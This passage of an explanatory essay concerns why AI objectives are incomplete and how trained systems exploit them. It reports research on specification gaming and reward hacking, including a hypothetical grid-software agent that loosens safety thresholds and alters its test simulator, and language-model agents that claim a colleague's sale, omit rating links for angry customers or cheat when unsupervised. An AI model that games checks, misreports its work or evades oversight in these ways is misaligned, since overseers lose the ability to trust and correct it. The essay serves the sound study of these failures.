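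The number of these combinations that matter depends on what the robot can do. A robot that can change ten of the conditions can reach at most 1,024 combinations from where it starts. If it gets a new arm that lets it change twenty more, it can reach up to about a billion. A hardware upgrade can therefore make an unchanged objective inadequate.

### What stays the same, and what might go wrong

Researchers who tried to describe actions in logic met a related problem decades before anyone applied it to rewards. According to *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first observed, in work published in 1969, that a program needs a description of what an action leaves unchanged, as well as when it is possible and what it changes. The statement that a dropped cup ends up on the floor does not imply that the cup keeps its colour. The **frame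 problem** is how to represent all these non-effects without writing each one down. With 50 actions and 200 facts, there are 10,000 pairs to consider, and in nearly all of them the action leaves the fact unchanged.

An action's effects can also cause further effects. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) describes the **ramification problem** as the difficulty of stating them all. A robot that drags a table across a room also moves the lamp on it, and may pull the lamp's plug from the wall.

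The **qualification problem** is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many conditions someone lists, another person can think of one more.

Default assumptions solve much of this for a program that only makes predictions. It can assume that a fact persists unless it knows of something that changes it, and that a boat works unless it knows of something that prevents it. Circumscription, the method McCarthy named his paper after, is a formal rule for jumping to such conclusions. If the program later learns of a leak, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat works. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) discusses another approach, which uses rules that need only hold with high probability. These methods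 work because most actions leave most things unchanged.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) applies the frame problem to rewards. Designers usually specify what to do, but they may forget the much larger set of things not to do. When predicting the result of an action, a program assumes that any fact left out of the action's description stays the same. This default doesn't help with rewards, because a reward function that omits an attribute gives the same score whatever happens to that attribute. A robot whose reward function omits the vase can therefore predict correctly that the vase will break and still walk into it.

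People want many changes that they forget to mention, so designers can't rely on a default that anything the objective omits should stay as it is. In one of Shah and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a toy train stops running unless someone gives it a new battery, but the designer rewards the robot only for reaching a door. Robots with an added penalty for changing things in general left the battery alone, and the train stopped.

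Errors in an objective are also harder for the system to detect. A program that wrongly assumes a boat is sound can detect water coming in and revise its assumption. But a robot whose objective leaves out a vase gets the reward it expected when it breaks the vase, so it has no evidence of a mistake. A rule about what matters that is right in nearly all ordinary situations would be excellent for prediction, but it isn't enough for an optimiser, which may steer towards the exceptions, as in the railway example.

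### When the concepts change

A capable system may also replace its whole description of the world. An agent's **ontology** is the set of states or objects in its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term **ontological crisis** for cases where an agent adopts a new ontology in which its old objective has no clear meaning. Suppose an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its objective defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it might then be unable to tell how to score a state.

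Designers could avoid the crisis by forbidding the agent to change its ontology, but de Blanc thought such an agent would not be very powerful. They could also define the objective by the agent's sensor readings, which remain available in any model. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world outside the agent, and the agent may manipulate the readings. The cleaning robot that hid dust under the rug exploited the same weakness.

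De Blanc instead tried to translate the objective from the old model to the new one. In his test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A computer searched for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that would let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. For example, the agent could predict the result of a step in the five-place model by translating its position into the four-place model, taking the step there and translating back.

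The best of ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors correctly, so the objective of standing at the right-hand end survived intact. Because the new middle place had no exact counterpart, the translation assigned it to each of the two old inner places with a probability of about one half. This was harmless for an agent meant to stand at the end. If the objective had instead been to stand in the second place from the left, its translation would have given a full point for the new second place and half a point for the middle, a value nobody had chosen.

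De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and large models would require too much computation.

A translation built to preserve predictions also does not identify which new distinctions people care about, and faster computers would not change that. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. Suppose the robot's first model groups both as small objects on the floor, and its objective rewards throwing them away. A better model separates rubbish from lost property. Both new categories correspond to the old one, so the translated objective gives the same reward for throwing away either. The objective was always wrong about phones, but a correct one could not be written in the old model.

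### The objectives of simulated cars

Most adults understand driving well, but researchers have found it hard to write good rewards for it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving policies with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They developed eight checks for common faults and closely studied the rewards in ten of the papers, often corresponding with the researchers who had designed them.

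One check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The table gives the estimates for four of the nine.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
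|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA, a simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Navigating a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward does include a penalty for collisions. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes earns 500 points for distance and 3 for its increase in speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. The damage penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger for a parked car to score as high.

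A safe arrival still has the highest score in every row, so a perfect driver would not choose to crash. The low penalties matter when the car can't be sure of arriving safely. Under seven of the nine rewards, driving scores better than staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash halfway. For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. In one, the intersection task, a safe crossing scores 1.8 points more than staying parked and a crash scores 9.1 less, so about five safe crossings make up for one crash. Each crossing covers about 20 metres, so driving scores better even if the car crashes about every 110 metres.

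Under the strictest of the nine rewards, crashing about once every kilometre would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash once every 2,000 kilometres. To require 2,000 kilometres between crashes, the designers of the intersection task would have had to raise the crash penalty from 10 points to about 180,000.

These estimates depend on assumed speeds and distances, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would close so large a gap. The designers also had a reason to keep penalties low, since a system penalised heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggested starting with a better driving policy, or raising the penalty to its proper level as the driving improves.

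Knox and colleagues were confident that in 13 of the 19 papers, the reward depended on how the car drove as well as on the results. Some of these rewards included a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane, and one included a penalty for changing lanes. Guidance like this can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with the resulting policy. Knox and colleagues warned that a reward adjusted in this way may suit only the conditions in which the designers tested it.

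Even a single attribute can be hard to define. An obvious measure of progress is the share of the route that the car completes. By this measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues said they would prefer the cancellations. Being left halfway to a chemist's shop is also worse for a passenger who needs urgent medicine than for one who wants a snack, and the car is unlikely to know why the passenger is going.

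One of the eight checks is whether the reward omits anything that matters. This helps designers look for omissions, but they can't check for effects that nobody has imagined. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports finding no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It also argues that driving is too complex for anyone to verify manually that a reward does not encourage unwanted behaviour.

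### How people complete incomplete instructions

Employers can't list everything that matters either, yet the people they hire seldom break a vase because it is in their way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, used the economics and law of contracts to explain why. A *complete contingent contract* would specify a worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts. The parties may also prefer to renegotiate later, when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found a parallel in reward design for each reason.

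An omission can be deliberate. Paying for measurable work draws effort away from work that can't be measured, so it is sometimes better to leave both out of the contract.

Suppose an employer hires someone to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the implied terms that law and custom add to the written contract. A worker who ignores these terms may have to pay for the damage, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

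Whether these implied terms forbid breaking a vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But it matters again if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. These exceptions resemble the endless conditions for using McCarthy's rowboat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that building a community's particular norms into a machine would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. They proposed instead that machines learn to predict which actions people would condemn, and penalise those actions when choosing what to do.

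Incomplete instructions work between people with the help of consequences such as dismissal and disgrace, which restrain workers who already care about income and reputation. These consequences have no effect on a robot unless its designers build them into its objective, and how they do this matters. If the robot loses reward only when somebody complains, it can avoid the loss by hiding anything it breaks. A penalty for anything that people would condemn if they knew about it would remove that incentive, but the robot would then need to predict their judgement accurately in situations that have never arisen.

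### What a richer model can protect

An open world contains more things that a system can damage, but the system can avoid some of that damage if it knows more about the world. If a robot's model doesn't include vases, even a perfectly worded penalty for breaking them won't help it avoid them. The cars in Boston had a sensible objective, but didn't know that edging forward could startle the gulls into moving. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that developers solved the problem by adding this knowledge later.

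Background knowledge also lets short instructions cover more situations. McCarthy (2003) observed in *Elaboration Tolerance* that natural language adapts well to new circumstances when people combine it with what they already know. For example, "Don't break anything valuable" covers objects the speaker has never seen, as long as the listener can tell which ones are valuable.

A system may even infer some of what its designers forgot to specify. Shah and colleagues simulated a robot in a room where a person, Alice, had already been moving around. The robot was rewarded only for reaching a purple door, and a fragile vase stood intact in the middle of the room. The robot's algorithm compared objectives Alice might have had by how likely each made the room's present state. It inferred that she probably wanted to keep the vase, and the robot walked around it. With the toy train, one battery was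 missing and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted it to run and supplied the next battery.

The strength of such evidence depends on what Alice would have done if she had not cared. Suppose an indifferent Alice would have broken the vase half the time and a careful Alice never would. The intact vase then doubles the odds that she is careful, and ten intact vases, each with the same independent chance of breaking, would multiply the odds by 1,024. If the vase stands where Alice would never have walked, it would be intact whether or not she cared, so it provides no evidence. In that version of the experiment, the robot broke the vase when it knew where Alice had started.

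Shah and colleagues also gave the robot an accurate model of how its world worked and a ready-made count of broken vases. A robot without a concept of broken vases could not have drawn the conclusion, so in this experiment the richer model did protect something the designer's reward had left out.

Knowledge alone does not provide this protection. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot may see that it has scratched a wall without recognising the scratch as undesirable. The robot in the experiment avoided the vase because its algorithm added Alice's inferred wishes to its objective. A robot given only the designer's reward could use the same detailed model to calculate that walking through the vase was quicker.

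## How much information a safe objective would need

Suppose a company has a coding agent improve the software that runs a power grid. The company rewards the agent for reducing outages and for writing code that passes tests in a simulator. Some outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The agent scores well, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

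The example comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a March 2026 paper by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy. They point out that a designer who noticed either trick could usually change the reward to rule it out, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. They therefore ask how much an objective must convey about what people want in order to be safe, and give the answer in bits.

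### Counting what an objective conveys

Information here means **mutual information**, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the true objective is equally likely to be any of 1,024 candidates. A proxy objective that identifies the right one carries 10 bits about it, because ten yes-or-no answers can single out one candidate from 1,024. A proxy that rules out half the candidates carries 1 bit. A proxy written without any regard to people's wishes carries none, even if it is a million lines long.

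The true objective can be treated as uncertain even though the designers presumably know what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain in a sequel, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, that designers could write down their preferences if they had enough time, but until they do, they don't know what the finished program would look like. The mutual information measures how much of this work the proxy contains, whether the designers wrote the proxy by hand or trained it on data.

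### Two ways to ignore what people want

An agent that knows neither what people want nor how the world works is useless but does little harm. If a coding agent typed at random, its files wouldn't run, and the grid would carry on much as before. But an agent that knows exactly how the world works and skilfully maximises an objective unrelated to people's wishes is usually disastrous. If it wanted only to make one warning light flash as often as possible, it might wreck the grid to do so.

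The March paper uses these two kinds of agent to define catastrophe. It calls the average value of the best uninformed behaviour the *contemporary* level, and the average value of maximising an uninformed objective the *primordial* level. A safety threshold lies between them. An objective is safe if an agent that maximises it reaches the threshold on average, and catastrophic otherwise.

For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, uninformed behaviour might be worth 0.9 and maximising an arbitrary objective might be worth 0.01, with the threshold at 0.5. Because the threshold applies to an average, an objective that led to a perfect result half the time and ruin the other half would barely meet it.

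### A list of fallbacks

In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose 1% of all outcomes are safe and 25% are attainable. The designer writes the proxy without knowing which outcomes are attainable. The agent does know, and it brings about the one with the highest proxy score.

Identifying one safe outcome and giving it the top score is not enough, because that outcome will be unattainable three times in four. The agent will then move on to the next outcome in the proxy's ranking, which has only a 1% chance of being safe. The designer therefore needs to put more safe outcomes near the top as fallbacks.

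Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into four groups, and only one group, also chosen at random, is attainable. The agent will choose the highest-ranked outcome in that group. The designer has to prepare a good choice for all four groups, although the agent will use only one. Without any information, the top outcome in each group has a 1% chance of being safe. Raising that chance to 50% takes about 2.3 bits per group, or 9.3 bits in all.

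The paper's first theorem extends this reasoning to outcomes of any value up to 1:

bits the proxy carries about the true objective ≥ *D* / *a*

Here *a* is the **attainability** of the most attainable outcome. This is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are. It is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability *t*, the safety threshold, and one that lands heads with probability *b*, the baseline term:

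*D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))

The baseline term is the primordial level, plus half a standard deviation to allow for outcomes with negative values. If no outcome has a negative value, the primordial level alone is enough.

With *t* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, *D* is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.505, or about 2.3 bits. The table shows the resulting bound for several levels of attainability and a much lower baseline.

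| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Bound with baseline 0.01 | Bound with baseline 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2.3 bits | 9 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 23 bits | 90 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.3 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 290 terabytes | 1,100 terabytes |

The bound of 0.3 megabytes is about the size of a short novel in plain text. If designers gathered that much information by asking people which of two results they preferred, they would need at least 2.3 million answers, since each answer conveys at most one bit. A large company could afford to collect that many. Gathering 290 terabytes at one answer a second would take one person about 74 million years.

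The paper calls the amount of information a safe objective needs prohibitive, but whether it is depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Attainability has a larger effect than the baseline. Dividing attainability by 10,000 multiplies the bound by 10,000, while dividing the baseline by 10,000 multiplies the bound by less than four.

For the grid agent, the authors treat an outcome as the entire history of what the agent will observe, including users' requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one history might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them as fallbacks. But terabytes are the size of a full description, and *D* depends only on how much information it takes to find a safe history. If one history in a hundred is safe, finding a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, however long it is.

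Safe outcomes could be much rarer than that. The November paper gives the example of a world in the building game Minecraft with a billion cells, each containing one of 440 kinds of block. A full description of one state takes about 1.1 gigabytes. If a designer would accept any state in which 10,000 particular cells contained the right blocks, *D* would be about 44,000 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the bound would be 5.5 gigabytes.

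The bound shrinks as the agent becomes able to attain more outcomes. If the agent could bring about any outcome, the designer would need to identify only one safe outcome, with no fallbacks. No real agent has that much control over an exact history, because it can't determine everything its users will type next year. But it might reliably attain a broad result, such as a year without a blackout. Whether the theorem can treat such a result as a single outcome depends on how similar the histories within it are.

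### When outcomes resemble one another

The first theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about any other. Under this assumption, telling a system that a blackout on Tuesday would be bad tells it nothing about a blackout on Wednesday. People's values are not independent in this way, and if they were, no system could learn them from examples.

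A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. Grouping lowers the bound if it raises *a*. Suppose each group contains a thousand outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable is then about one in a thousand, and the bound falls from 0.3 megabytes to about 290 bytes.

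The authors doubt that grouping would help this much, because they expect similar outcomes to be attainable or unattainable together. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable whenever one is, the group is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound does not fall. That assumption is plausible for histories that differ by one line in a log, but less so for a group as broad as every year without a blackout.

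The second theorem still assumes that nothing carries over between groups. This can overstate the information a designer needs, because a general rule such as "keep the hospitals supplied" applies to many situations. The theorem also takes the groups as given, which understates the information needed, because knowing which outcomes people regard as alike is part of knowing what they value.

Both theorems also assume that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable. The November paper gives a reason to doubt this. People evolved on Earth, where oxygen is plentiful, so they want oxygen. If people tend to value things that are easy to keep, a designer can guess which safe outcomes will be attainable and so needs fewer fallbacks.

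### How bad is an unrelated goal?

The bound would also be much lower if maximising an arbitrary objective were less harmful than assumed. Raising the baseline term from 0.01 to 0.4 reduces *D* from 2.3 to 0.03 bits. If the baseline were above the safety threshold, the theorem would not apply.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the pessimistic view that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue their goals so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. It considers an informal argument and a leading formal argument for this view, and concludes that both face significant obstacles. If these arguments fail, the baseline could still be low, but an important input to the theorem would lack firm support.

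By November, Marklund and colleagues had become dissatisfied with defining catastrophe by what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They wrote that whether such a definition is valid depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious, and they proposed two other reference values. *Baseline value* is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is what they would get from a world history that is unrelated to their preferences and that a very short program can generate. In Minecraft, 12 symbols of Python are enough to fill the world with random blocks, but almost certainly too few to describe a city that anyone would want.

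Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it loses at least a fraction η of the difference between baseline value and orthogonal value. In a small simulated world in the November paper, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that reduces the value to 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the world's existing good state, and about 3.7 from improvements people would later make. An agent that preserved the present state but prevented any further improvement would therefore be catastrophic to a degree of about 0.47.

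Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe on a new scale of damage that does not assume a cause. They do not use Cross and colleagues' definition, the worst possible outcome, because a malicious agent would bring that about and the usual worry is about an indifferent one. They compare an indifferent agent to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture. Predicting a catastrophe on this scale still requires showing that an agent with the wrong objective would do that much damage.

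### Objectives that designers can revise

The agent in the theorems knows how the world works and finds the best attainable outcome according to its proxy. Developers often stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen. The March paper concedes that such a system is not explicitly maximising an objective when people use it, and leaves open whether it might behave as if it were. (The paper also proves that an imperfect proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law, which a later section covers.)

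In the theorems, the designer has to finish the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable, so the list of fallbacks is very long. Suppose instead that the agent could find the attainable outcomes and ask about them one at a time. If 1% of outcomes were safe, it would need about 100 questions on average to find a safe one. It would need no more questions even if only one outcome in 10¹⁵ were attainable, provided it could still find the attainable ones. The authors recommend research on agents that keep learning what people want, for much the same reason. Where safe outcomes are extremely rare, however, the agent would need a better method than asking about outcomes one by one.

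The agent also has to ask about the right situations. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies a system that learns from a limited number of questions when people's feedback is unreliable in some situations. Two possible reward functions differ only in those situations, so a system that rarely asks about them cannot tell which function is correct. Randomly chosen questions can easily miss these situations if they are rare. The paper proves that a system can overcome this barrier if it can direct its questions to the unreliable situations, but this requires someone to know where they are.

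Answers may also mislead in a way that more answers would not correct. People often choose something because of what it leads to. A person who takes a better-paid job may want the money only for a house, but a system that learns from the choice may treat money as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a standard method of learning rewards from human choices can confuse means and ends in this way. In the paper's main example, even slight confusion leads to severe misalignment when a system maximises the learned reward.

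### Judging actions instead of outcomes

The simplest safe instruction for the grid agent is to do nothing. Following it requires no information about what people want, and leaves the grid about as it would have been without the agent. The theorems don't apply to this instruction because it is a rule about actions, and they cover only *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The nearest consequentialist objective would be "keep the grid as it is", and an agent that maximised this might lock the engineers out to stop them from changing anything.

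Doing nothing is also useless, so a practical system would need judgements about which actions are worth taking. A person can make these judgements as the agent proposes each action. For example, an engineer could reject a proposal to loosen the safety thresholds without first ranking every possible future of the grid.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this principle, developed at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can earn credit by making later rewards easier to get. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward for each action. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a trick that earns reward several steps later, unless the overseer approves of the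 first step.

In one experiment, a language model turned a request in plain English into test cases, then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer, so trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues also found that when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes, tricks that took several steps could reappear.

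This method requires people to predict outcomes rather than specify them. An engineer who can't foresee the effects of a change to the grid software may approve a dangerous one, and the agent still has an incentive to make its proposals look good. MONA also cannot prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It may also prevent some excellent plans, because the agent has no reason to learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging each move as it was made would probably have rejected it.

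## What trained systems do with incomplete objectives

The theorems about incomplete objectives describe a system that finds the highest score available. Trained systems learn from the behaviour they try, so they may never find that score. Experimenters have still produced many systems that score well while failing at the intended task.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example, in which a system learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, but they rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. DeepMind (2020) later explained that such rewards can make learning easier but also change the optimal policy. In this game, the optimal policy became going round in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

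One can identify the fault in such cases by asking whether a perfect measure of what the reward stood in for would have solved the problem. It would have for the boat, because the green blocks stood in for progress round the course and a circling boat makes none, so the fault was a flawed measure. A perfect measure of gold would not have helped Midas, because his wish left out other things he valued.

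### Larger networks and lower true rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable systems do more harm with a faulty reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained neural networks of different sizes on them, and scored the results with a true reward they had not used in training. The table sorts the nine rewards by the test above. Four of them include the right things but give them the wrong weights, which is neither an omission nor a flawed measure.

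| Task | What is wrong with the reward | Fault | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Flawed measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near a junction | Flawed measure | Yes, abruptly |
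| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Omitted value | Yes, abruptly |
| Diabetes | Ignores the cost of treatment | Omitted value | Yes, without an abrupt shift |
| Video game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No |
| Video game | Rewards surviving without shooting instead of points | Flawed measure | No |

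In one traffic task, the network controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a highway. Pan and colleagues wanted shorter journeys but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let their cars join, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it joins and everyone drives at 25 metres a second, the average speed is 25. If it keeps waiting and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the waiting car never finishes its journey.

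In the epidemic task, the network tightened or relaxed social distancing in a simulated population, and its reward covered public health and the economy. Larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they did this when the public could see few signs of infection, and Pan and colleagues counted the likely unrest as a political harm that the reward left out. Someone less concerned about that harm might prefer the larger networks' policy.

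In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so they must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they avoided. A patient who struggles to pay for insulin could reasonably want the cheaper treatment.

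There was little warning of these failures. In most of the tasks, the faulty reward and the true one had a strong positive correlation, including tasks where true reward fell. Where the fall was abrupt, the larger network had switched to a different kind of behaviour, so tests on smaller networks would not have revealed the problem. Four faulty rewards did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on one of them, which gave smooth movement too little weight, eventually lowered the true reward.

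### A reward that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can optimise a reward model's predictions of human ratings before its answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a smaller model's scores and checked the results with the gold model. The gold model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

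The proxy was flawed only as a measure. It left out nothing of value, because the smaller models were learning to predict the gold score, which was the true objective by definition.

One of the two methods of optimisation was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised behaviour and the original. The gain in gold score was close to

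*d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at *d* = α/2β and has vanished by *d* = α/β. Since *d* is a square root, the gain vanishes at four times the divergence that gives the best result. With best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If choosing among 100 answers gave the best result, a developer would have to choose among about 5 million to lose the whole gain, assuming that the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues developed it from choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

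With reinforcement learning, the gain was close to *d*(α − β ln *d*). It vanishes at about 7.4 times the best divergence.

The gold score would not fall if the reward models' errors were independent and followed a bell curve. The errors must therefore have been of another kind, perhaps dependent, as Kwa and colleagues suspected.

Pan and colleagues found that larger systems exploited the reward more, but Gao and colleagues did not find this when they compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

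A reward model that learns from more comparisons is harder to exploit, but the benefit grows very slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It also proves that, in a simplified model of the problem, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The rule fitted the experimental results much better than growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or to its square root. For the smallest reward models, growth in proportion to the logarithm fitted about equally well.

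### Language models that game their tests

Language models now work as agents that can run programs and use files, which gives them more ways to exploit a flawed measure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model logging confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter has too few valid sales to meet its quota, but can meet it by logging a colleague's sale as its own. In another, a model has to summarise an article from an empty file, and a loose automatic check accepts any summary in the right format. In a third, a customer service model has to give every customer a link for rating it, but can avoid bad ratings by leaving out the link when a customer is angry.

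A better measure would remove most of these opportunities. The exception is a multiple-choice setting that offers a high reward for a misaligned action. This is closer to an omission, because the reward doesn't reflect what is wrong with the action.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested frontier models from 2025, all of which exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. The second model in each pair was the first after further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In all four pairs, the rate of exploitation was higher after this training, by 32% to 170% of the earlier rate. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

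Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to reach an exploit. The later models' outputs also mentioned weaknesses in the scoring more often, though the earlier models may have detected them without reporting them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine how much of the exploitation came from rewarding similar tricks during training and how much came from a general style of reasoning.

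Overall, every model exploited the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though the difference was small for some, and each model had at least one setting where the effect was reversed. Forbidding the specific exploit lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploitation almost disappeared from the sales setting but fell much less in the coding ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers usually can't forbid every exploit by name, because they don't know them all.

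### Why more training does not correct the failure

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes small simulated worlds with two scores, a visible reward that the agent receives and a hidden one that reflects what the designers want. Agents of the time learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text and gave them to language models without explaining the goal. The table shows average results for GPT-5-mini, one of the four models they tested without further training.

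| World | Unwanted behaviour | Fault | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes a box to where nobody can move it back | Omitted value | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Absent Supervisor | Takes a forbidden short cut, which loses reward only if a supervisor is present | Flawed measure | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Uses a bucket that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Flawed measure | 13.3 | 3.4 |

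A fourth world, Boat Race, resembles CoastRunners. The agent earns reward by entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model, completed laps. Some of the failures occurred because the models weren't told the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another version of the larger model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told.

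Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no similar gap between the two. In Boat Race, training raised the visible reward of the two largest models to about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0. Both models had learned to go back and forth over one tile.

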